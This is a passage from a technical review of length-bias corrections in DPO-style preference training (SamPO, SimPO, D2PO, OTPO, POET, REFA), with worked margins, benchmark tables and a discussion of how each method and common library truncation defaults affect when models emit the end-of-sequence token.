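When the chosen responses were shorter, DPO damaged the model, and its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 37.2% to 6.0%. SamPO used the same labels and avoided most of the damage, so a preference for brevity in the labels can't be the whole explanation. All the surplus tokens in this subset were in rejected responses, and DPO pushed down the probability of every one. However, SamPO left the average score almost unchanged, so it prevented harm but the model gained little from these pairs.

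On AlpacaEval 2, SamPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO, at 17.6% versus 15.0% for Tulu 2 and 32.0% versus 23.2% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its answers were also about 10% shorter than DPO's. Lu and colleagues also trained a model based on Qwen1.5 72B and had 30 annotators mark its answers as acceptable or incorrect. The annotators accepted 78.2% of answers with SamPO, 72.0% with DPO and 70.0% before preference training.

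Three training runs of Llama 3 with different seeds tested the effect of random sampling in a version of SamPO that also updates the reference model between rounds. The length-controlled win rates were 34.0%, 34.4% and 35.1%, so the effect of the sampling largely averages out over a full training run. The choice of β mattered more. In runs of one pass through the data, raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 33.1% to 26.7%.

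Later comparisons were less favourable to SamPO. It had a higher length-controlled rate than DPO in five of the ten settings that Shao and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested between them. It did better in all three comparisons on UltraFeedback's original responses, but in only two of seven on the trained model's own responses. Xiao and colleagues' comparison with POET, where SamPO did much better than DPO, also used the original responses. SamPO may help less with self-generated responses because several answers from one model differ less in length, which leaves less to correct.

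SamPO could supply the missing counterparts in a prefix-wise loss. If it draws rejected tokens 1, 3, 4 and 6 and keeps them in order, they pair with the four chosen tokens, and the margins are 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. But the pairing would change with every draw, and paired tokens would no longer end prefixes of equal length. Lu and colleagues put both sums into a single log-sigmoid and did not try this pairing.

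### Averaging over the response

Dividing each score by the response's length removes the advantage of having more terms. SimPO does this without a reference model. As Im and colleagues write it, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\beta\gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and γ sets how far the chosen response should lead. Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and averages the token log-ratios instead:

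$$s(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\ell_i.$$

In the example, the chosen response averages 0.20 and the rejected one averages −0.18, a difference of 0.38. With β at 1, the margin is therefore a fifth of DPO's.

The difference in scale between summed and averaged scores grows with length, so averaging needs a much larger β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calculates this β by multiplying the one for summed scores by the median response length in the training data. For one dataset, this gives 0.05 × 364.5, or about 18.2. After each score is multiplied by its β, the two are equal for responses of exactly the median length.

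*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* reports that adding length normalisation to its weighted loss without such an adjustment clearly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper notes that the change effectively reduces β, so the lower scores may reflect the scale of the margin more than the averaging itself.

Lu and colleagues rescale each pair separately, multiplying the difference between the averages by the mean of the two lengths. In the example, this gives 5 × 0.383, or about 1.92. Multiplying by the shorter length instead would give 1.53, which is SamPO's expected margin. The same match holds for any pair, so SamPO is a random version of averaging scaled by the shorter length.

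Averaging also makes each token of a long response count for less. The gradient weight on a token is

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\sigma(-\text{margin}).$$

With β at 1, this is about 0.10 for each chosen token in the example and 0.07 for each rejected one. In a pair of 400 and 100 tokens, each token of the longer response gets a quarter of the push of a token in the shorter one. The same happens between pairs, so at the start of training a wrong number in a 400-token solution gets a tenth of the push it would get in a 40-token solution, although the error may be just as serious.

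Rescaling by the pair's mean length removes most of the difference in token weights between long and short pairs, but not the difference within a pair. If the two responses have 400 and 100 tokens, each token in the longer one gets 0.625 times the weight it would have in an ordinary sum, and each token in the shorter one gets 2.5 times, before the sigmoid factor is applied.

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, bases a justification on the labels. Models that annotate preference data tend to choose long answers, so she assumes their reward is a response's length multiplied by an underlying quality per token. Training should optimise only the quality per token. Setting that quality equal to the average log-probability gives SimPO's loss without γ.

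Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and explains that she worked backwards from the result. The derivation also has a problem with signs. A log-probability is never positive, so multiplying its average by the length would make the annotator's reward fall as a response grows, contrary to the assumption. Length-normalised DPO doesn't always have this problem, because an average log-ratio can be positive.

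The results are mixed. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) attributes shorter answers and more stable training to length-normalised DPO. For Tulu 2, however, Lu and colleagues' rescaled average reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.5%, slightly below DPO's 15.0% and well below SamPO's 17.6%. They think averaging hides the variation between tokens, which random sampling preserves.

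SimPO did well on Llama 3 8B Instruct in their tests, scoring 31.3%, but it lowered Tulu 2 from 10.0% to 7.8%. On a dialogue dataset, a small model trained with SimPO gave answers averaging 15 tokens. Where the preferred response offered to provide some links, the model wrote only "Sure!" In tests by Shao and colleagues, Llama 3 scored 0.8% after SimPO training on UltraFeedback's original responses and 50.3% after training on its own responses. SimPO also removes the reference model, so these failures may not come from the averaging.

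Averaging shrinks the contribution of each of the six rejected tokens, but positions 5 and 6 still have no chosen token to compare with. It could complement proportional division, in which each part of the longer response contains more tokens than the corresponding part of the shorter one. With two parts, averaging within each would change the example's margins from 1.0 and 0.9 to 0.43 and 0.33.

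### Reducing the weight with position

D2PO multiplies each token's log-ratio by a factor that shrinks along the response. With positions counted from 1, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2PO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^{\,i-1}\ell^{\,w}_i-\beta\sum_{j=1}^{M}\gamma^{\,j-1}\ell^{\,l}_j\right),$$

where γ is now a decay factor and has nothing to do with SimPO's target. Setting γ to 1 gives DPO. Shao and colleagues got their best results at 0.98. In the example, this lowers the margin only from 1.90 to 1.82, because the responses are so short.

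D2PO gives a token a weight of about 0.37 at position 50 and 0.018 at position 200. The weights of an endless response would add up to 50, and the first 200 tokens account for 98% of that total. D2PO therefore acts as a soft cutoff at a fixed position, whatever the length of the other response. It nearly equalises the total weights of 100-token and 400-token responses, at 43.4 and 50.0. It has less effect on short pairs, where a 40-token response still has 1.7 times the total weight of a 20-token one.

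Shao and colleagues chose this form after comparing three chat models with their DPO-trained versions. The token distributions differed most near the start of a response, where the models were also least certain. This matches the argument for POET.

Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral NeMo 12B, trained on their own responses, had length-controlled win rates 5.9, 6.3 and 8.8 points higher with D2PO than with DPO, and Arena-Hard scores 4.9, 9.7 and 3.3 points higher. Training on UltraFeedback's original responses gave smaller length-controlled gains, between 2.2 and 5.1 points. The gain was also smaller in Xiao and colleagues' comparison with POET.

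The shape of the decay mattered. For Gemma, exponential decay reached 59.7%, compared with 54.7% for truncation, which keeps only an initial share of each response, and 53.4% for DPO. The paper's text describes truncation as worse than DPO, but the reported scores for truncation are slightly higher on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Setting γ above 1, which gives later tokens more weight than earlier ones, did worse than DPO.

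Like truncation, a fixed decay is risky where the end of a response decides whether it is correct. In a mathematical solution of 135 tokens, the last token has a weight of about 0.07. On GSM8K with Llama 3, D2PO still scored slightly higher than DPO (72.0% against 70.5%), but both scored below the original model (78.5%). As with POET, the training data were general instructions, not mathematical solutions.

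D2PO also leaves the longer response's extra tokens without counterparts, but a similar decay could reduce their effect. With a 100-token chosen response and a 400-token rejected one, 300 of the 400 terms in a token-level prefix-wise loss have no chosen counterpart, so they carry 75% of the total weight when all terms count equally. Multiplying each term by 0.98 for every earlier position would cut that share to about 13%.

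### Matching tokens by meaning

OTPO, the method of Li and colleagues (2025), compares the content of tokens instead of their positions. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. The calculation has four steps:

1. The language model represents each token in its last layer as a vector, which also reflects the preceding text.
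2. The cost $M_{ij}$ is the distance between the vectors for chosen token $i$ and rejected token $j$.
3. A transport plan $\Gamma$ assigns an amount $\Gamma_{ij}$ to every such pair of tokens, with more going to pairs that are close together.
4. The weight of a token is the total amount that the plan assigns to it, rescaled so that the weights on each side add up to the shorter length.

The plan minimises

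$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij}+\epsilon_1\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij}+\epsilon_2\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(a,\mathbf{1})+\mathrm{KL}(b,\mathbf{1})\bigr],$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the token totals before rescaling and $\mathbf{1}$ gives every token a total of 1. The middle term spreads the plan over many pairs, and the last keeps the weights from moving too far from DPO's. The constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the strength of each. Because the last term is only a penalty, a token with no close match can receive less than its full share.

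Such a plan could connect the two occurrences of "capital" in the answers "The capital is Canberra" and "Well the capital is Sydney", although they are at different positions. It would probably give "Well" a low weight. In the four-and-six-token example, the weights on each side would add up to 4, but each weight would depend on the model's vectors.

Li and colleagues reason that content in both responses is more likely to be relevant to the question. This can fail when the reason for the label appears in only one response. Giving less weight to unshared content is perhaps right for an irrelevant digression, but it also discounts an invented fact or an extra, incorrect step. Saini and colleagues did nearly the opposite and improved DPO by masking frequent tokens that often occur in both responses.

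Li and colleagues found that OTPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four of their main comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.2 points. The gain was largest for Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, where they also tested the parts of the method separately.

| Token weights | Equal totals on both sides | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (DPO) | no | 48.1 |
| From the transport plan | no | 48.5 |
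| Uniform | yes | 52.6 |
| From the transport plan | yes | 53.4 |

Most of the gain comes from equal totals. Matching by meaning adds 0.4 points without equal totals and 0.8 points with them. Neither increase exceeds the standard error that Oi and colleagues reported on the same test.

The third row is also SamPO without the random draw, since it gives each token of the longer response its average weight under SamPO. SamPO scored 52.2% in this setting, so random sampling had no visible advantage over a fixed weight, contrary to what Lu and colleagues proposed. Their rescaled average used the mean length instead of the shorter one, which might partly explain its weaker result.

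OTPO comes closest to giving each token a meaningful counterpart, because its plan connects each token to one or more tokens in the other response. A loss could apply the log-sigmoid to each connected pair and weight the result by $\Gamma_{ij}$. The rejected response's tokens at positions 5 and 6 would then be compared with tokens in the chosen response. But the compared tokens would have prefixes of different lengths, so this loss would need a different preference model from ADPO's. Li and colleagues instead add up the weighted scores before making a single comparison.

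### Length corrections in recent open models

Some open model releases now use length averaging. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses length-normalised DPO with β = 5. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses the same loss and β, because a summed margin grows with the number of tokens and so partly reflects length instead of quality. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a study of training settings, uses this combination to train an Olmo 2 model and calls it the OLMo setting.

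Not every developer normalises DPO by length. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an 8-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model with ordinary summed DPO and a β of 0.5. This value is not directly comparable with the length-normalised β of 5, which is divided by the number of tokens in the response. For a 400-token response, that division gives a coefficient of 0.0125 per token, a fortieth of LLM-jp-4's. The two would be equal only for a ten-token response. None of the three releases uses SamPO, D2PO or OTPO, though three are too few to show what most developers do.

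The Olmo developers also correct the data. In a fifth of their unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one, so for the Instruct models they limited the difference in the conversational pairs to 100 tokens. This made the answers shorter and lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks, but the developers almost always preferred the model with shorter answers when they tried it themselves. After further reinforcement learning, it also performed better than the model without length control.

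## How each treatment affects when the model stops writing

A model's answer ends at the first end-of-sequence (EOS) token sampled, so training changes answer length by changing the probability of EOS at each position. The loss changes this probability directly when it includes the EOS token of a training response. Other tokens in the loss change it indirectly, because the probabilities of all tokens at a position add up to one.

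### Which EOS tokens each treatment trains

DPO raises the probability of the chosen response's EOS and lowers that of the rejected response's EOS, whichever response is shorter. The table shows how the other treatments affect these two tokens in the example pair, first with the original labels and then with the labels swapped. The numbers are gradient weights with β = 1.

| Treatment | Chosen shorter: chosen EOS | Chosen shorter: rejected EOS | Rejected shorter: chosen EOS | Rejected shorter: rejected EOS |
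|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | up, 0.13 | down, 0.13 | up, 0.87 | down, 0.87 |
| Scored padding, k = 1 | up, 0.38 | down, 0.48 | up, 0.52 | down, 0.62 |
| Zero-filling, k = 1 | up, 0.38 | down, 0.48 | up, 0.52 | down, 0.62 |
| Truncation with DPO | up, 0.20 | absent | absent | down, 0.80 |
| Proportional division, m = 2 | up, 0.29 | down, 0.29 | up, 0.71 | down, 0.71 |

The weights are larger with swapped labels because the example's log-ratios favour the four-token response. When training starts, every EOS that remains in the loss has a weight of 0.5.

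Under scored padding, the real EOS at position 6 can lose almost all its weight once the model has learned the padding. Proportional division keeps both real EOS tokens in the last part, where they share one weight, so training pushes the chosen response's EOS up and the rejected response's EOS down with equal strength, as in DPO.

### Truncation keeps one EOS per pair

When the responses in a pair differ in length, truncation removes the end-of-sequence (EOS) token from the longer one, so only the shorter one keeps its EOS. The pair then trains the model to stop where the shorter response ended if that response was chosen, and not to stop there if it was rejected.

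The net push therefore depends on the dataset. If the chosen response is shorter in a share $s$ of the pairs and there are no ties, the number of upward pushes minus downward pushes averages $2s-1$ per pair. In the Qwen3 pairs from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, so truncating 100 such pairs would leave about 18 upward pushes and 82 downward ones. In the Olmo 2 dataset, where the chosen response was longer 55% of the time, the split would be 45 to 55.

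An even split may still favour longer answers. A model that has already learned to stop might give EOS a probability of 0.9 at the end of a good answer. Training can raise that log-probability by only 0.11, but can lower it without limit. As with added EOS tokens, updates that raise the probability of EOS also get smaller as EOS becomes more likely, while updates that lower it get larger as EOS becomes less likely.

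Liu and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in ordinary DPO. DPO tends to make the model write longer answers when the chosen response is longer. When the chosen response is shorter, DPO discourages the longer one but doesn't necessarily make the model prefer the shorter one.

Truncation also removes text that affects stopping indirectly, which a count of EOS tokens misses. Suppose the longer, rejected response continues after a paragraph where the model gives EOS a probability of 0.3 and the actual next token 0.6. Pushing down the probability of that next token raises the EOS logit by 0.3 times the size of the push. A direct push on an EOS with a probability of 0.9 changes its logit by only 0.1 times the size of the push. So one ordinary token at a natural stopping point can affect stopping more than the response's own EOS.

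When the chosen response is shorter, truncation removes a downward push on EOS, but it also removes tail tokens whose suppression made stopping more likely. When the rejected response is shorter, truncation removes an upward push on EOS, but it also removes tail tokens whose promotion made continuing more likely. The direction of the direct push on EOS therefore depends on which case is more common in the dataset, but this alone doesn't determine whether truncation makes answers longer or shorter than DPO does.

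### Output lengths with POET

On Mistral-Base, POET shortened answers with DPO and lengthened them with SimPO. Xiao and colleagues also report average lengths for the other two methods they compared, shown in characters in the table. Before preference training, the average was 931 characters.

| Added method | With DPO | With SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,569 | 1,777 |
| POET | 1,401 | 1,939 |
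| SamPO | 1,319 | 1,789 |
| D2PO | 1,925 | 1,127 |

POET cuts the dataset the same way for both losses, so the balance of remaining EOS tokens is identical. That balance alone can't explain an 11% fall with DPO and a 9% rise with SimPO.

Part of the difference between POET's effects on DPO and SimPO may come from how the two methods weight tokens before POET is applied. For a pair of responses with 100 and 400 tokens, DPO gives both EOS tokens the same weight. SimPO averages over each response, so it already gives the shorter response's EOS four times the weight of the longer one's. Removing the longer response's EOS, as POET does, is therefore a bigger change for DPO. POET also removes the 300 extra tokens, which have much more influence on DPO's sum than on SimPO's average.

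The SamPO figures suggest that the surplus tokens matter more with DPO. SamPO keeps the longer response's EOS with a probability equal to the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, which is a quarter in this pair, but it still shortened DPO's answers more than POET did. Both methods use the same number of tokens from each response.

Both POET models wrote longer answers than the model they started from, as expected if the rejected responses were usually shorter. But ordinary DPO, which keeps both EOS tokens, also lengthened the answers. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often the chosen response was longer, so their results can't confirm even that truncation changes length in the predicted direction. DPO and SimPO also differed in learning rate, β and whether they used a reference model. A better test would mask the remaining EOS in each truncated pair, leave everything else unchanged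 and compare the output lengths.

Another of their experiments comes close to training without any EOS. They cut both responses to the length of the shorter one, then kept only part of what remained. The second cut removes the shorter response's EOS too, unless the program adds a new one.

| Share of the shared length kept | DPO, LC win rate (%) | SimPO, LC win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24.7 | 24.2 |
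| 75% | 26.7 | 24.5 |
| 50% | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| 25% | 23.5 | 19.9 |

Removing the last quarter did no visible harm with either loss. The model had already learned to stop during supervised training and apparently didn't need to learn it again during preference training. However, Xiao and colleagues don't report output lengths for these runs, and the length-controlled rate adjusts for length, so the answers could still have become longer or shorter.

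### Responses cut at the maximum length

Truncation can also be unintentional, when a response exceeds the training program's length limit. Hugging Face's DPO program by default allows 1,024 tokens for the prompt and response together, and cuts any excess from the end. With a 100-token prompt, 924 tokens remain for each response. If the responses have 500 and 1,200 tokens, only the shorter one keeps its EOS, so ordinary DPO has the same asymmetry as truncation to equal length. If both exceed 924 tokens, neither keeps its EOS.

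Cutting responses off at a length limit is most harmful if the model hasn't already learned to stop. vwxyzjn reported in *Learning to generate EOS tokens* that some models never learned to end their answers in supervised training. The cause was usually data preparation, which might not add an end-of-sequence (EOS) token to the training texts. For such a model, preference training could be the first stage with a direct signal for stopping, and the length limit would remove that signal from the longest responses.

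In March 2026, albertvillanova proposed in *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* that Hugging Face's program always keep the start of an overlong sequence. Another maintainer, qgallouedec, replied with a comparison of other training libraries.

| Library | Treatment of overlong pairs in DPO |
|---|---|
| torchtune | keeps the start by default, with an option to keep the end |
| LLaMA-Factory | mostly keeps the start |
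| OpenRLHF | truncates, then changes the last token to EOS |
| Axolotl | drops the pair |

Changing the last token to EOS gives every response an ending, but it may fall mid-sentence. If the response is the chosen one, DPO trains the model to stop there. The reference model might give EOS a probability of 0.0001 at such a point, so the token's log-ratio could rise to 9.2. With β at 0.1, this artificial EOS could add 0.92 to the margin, compared with about 0.01 for a real EOS that started at 0.9. An artificial EOS in a rejected response does less damage, because the model should learn not to stop mid-sentence.

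Keeping the end of the sequence preserves the real EOS but can remove the prompt. With the same 100-token prompt and 1,024-token limit, a 950-token response would lose the first 26 tokens of its prompt. A 1,200-token response would lose the whole prompt and its own first 176 tokens. The two responses would then have different prompts, but DPO's derivation needs them to share one so that the normalising constants cancel. Hugging Face has since deprecated this option and plans to remove it in version 2.0.

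Dropping the pair avoids both problems, and the maintainers discussed adding this as an option. But if the overlong response is usually the chosen one, dropping these pairs removes many examples in which the longer answer won, which shifts the remaining labels towards shorter answers.

### REFA and the length-averaging shortcut

Averaging a response's log-probabilities stops long responses from dominating the loss, but Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that it also lets a model lower the loss by ending poor responses early, without learning why they are poor. They call this the URSLA shortcut, after their conjecture "Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion".

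According to the conjecture, there are coherent responses for which the average log-probability per token rises with length, because later tokens are easier to predict. Gupta and colleagues found this trend in UltraFeedback responses with both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their argument then has three steps:

1. The loss falls when the average log-probability of a rejected response falls.
2. Under the conjecture, a shorter response has a lower average.
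3. Shortening rejected responses therefore lowers the loss.

Suppose a rejected response has six tokens with log-probabilities of −2.0, −1.6, −1.0, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.4, the last being EOS. The average is −1.0. If the response stopped after two tokens, with an unlikely EOS at −5.0, the average would be about −2.9. A loss that uses this average would therefore be lower with the shorter version as the rejected response.

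The proof's third step is weak because Gupta and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the response's length, whereas training changes the model's parameters and leaves the rejected response in the dataset at six tokens. Training never computes the loss on the shorter version. The gradient also lowers the probability of EOS at the end of the rejected response, which makes the model less likely to stop there. The model might still learn to stop early through indirect effects on other positions, or over several rounds in which it generates new training responses, but the proof doesn't cover either possibility.

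REFA (Reference-Free Alignment) combines an averaged loss with a penalty on early stopping. For each prompt, it divides the responses into a better group, with above-average rewards, and a poorer group. Each response's score $s(y)$ is β times its average log-probability. The main version, REFA-Dynamic, minimises

$$\log\!\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{B}{A}\right)+\lambda\sum_{y}\bigl(L-|y|\bigr)\,q(y),$$

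where $A$ and $B$ are the totals of $e^{s(y)}$ over the better and the poorer group, $q(y)$ is the model's probability of EOS at the end of response $y$, $L$ is the length of the longest response to that prompt, and γ and λ are constants. With one response in each group, the first term is SimPO's loss with a required lead of log γ. The second term penalises the probability of EOS at the end of each response, in proportion to how much shorter that response is than the longest one. In the example pair, the multiplier is 2 for the four-token response and 0 for the six-token one.

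The penalty applies to good and poor responses alike. For example, a 100-token chosen response and a 400-token rejected one might have equal average log-probabilities. With the settings for Mistral-Base (β = 3, γ = 2 and λ = 0.00005), the first term then pushes the log-probability of the chosen EOS up with a strength of 0.02. If that EOS has a probability of 0.9, the penalty pushes its log-probability down with a strength of 0.0135, cancelling about two thirds of the upward push. So if a judge preferred the short answer for its brevity, the penalty removes much of what the model could learn from the pair about when to stop.

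The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The base models trained on UltraFeedback's original responses, and the chat models trained on their own responses. W-REFA, a variant that also adjusts each score by the response's reward, reached 24.6% and 26.6% on the two base models.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | REFA-Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 22.8 |
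| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 25.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 49.7 |

With standard errors of about 1.5 points, the gains over SimPO are clear for the Llama models but not for the Mistral ones. In a separate experiment with three rounds of newly generated responses, Llama-3-Instruct reached 52.2%, with a raw rate of 60.3%. SPPO, another iterative method, reached 38.8%, with a raw rate of 39.9%.

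These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the EOS penalty. Gupta and colleagues took the DPO and SimPO scores from earlier work. They trained the chat models with REFA on the two best and two worst of five responses, as ranked by a Skywork reward model. The DPO and SimPO scores for Llama-3-Instruct match the ones Oi and colleagues report for data labelled with PairRM. REFA's lead on that model may therefore come partly from better labels and more responses per prompt.

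On Mistral-Base, answers became longer as λ rose, and a moderate value of 0.00005 gave the best overall results. This shows more directly that the penalty controls length and can improve win rates. But any penalty on stopping should lengthen answers, so the result doesn't show that the shortcut had made them too short. Gupta and colleagues didn't measure whether averaging shortens poor answers in particular.

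Gupta and colleagues presented REFA at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025, but there seem to be no published replies or independent tests of the shortcut. Xiao and colleagues report output lengths that provide an indirect check. SimPO nearly doubled the length of Mistral-Base's answers and lengthened Llama-3-Base's from 976 to 1,777 characters and Gemma's from 1,558 to 1,854. Only Llama-3-Instruct's became shorter, from 1,932 to 1,805. Length averaging therefore does not generally make models stop early, although Lu and colleagues obtained dialogue answers of only 15 tokens with SimPO.

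Adjusting the EOS probability can also steer responses towards a target length. One of REFA's alternative penalties raises the probability of EOS at the end of every training response. In tests with Llama-3-Instruct, strengthening this penalty by increasing its weight, λ, made answers shorter, and the length-controlled win rate peaked at a λ of about 0.1. Another penalty discourages EOS before a fixed token budget and encourages it afterwards. With budgets of 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens, average lengths moved towards the target as λ rose, but too large a λ lowered the win rate. A single budget also suits some prompts poorly, and Gupta and colleagues found that it could produce answers clustered around two lengths.
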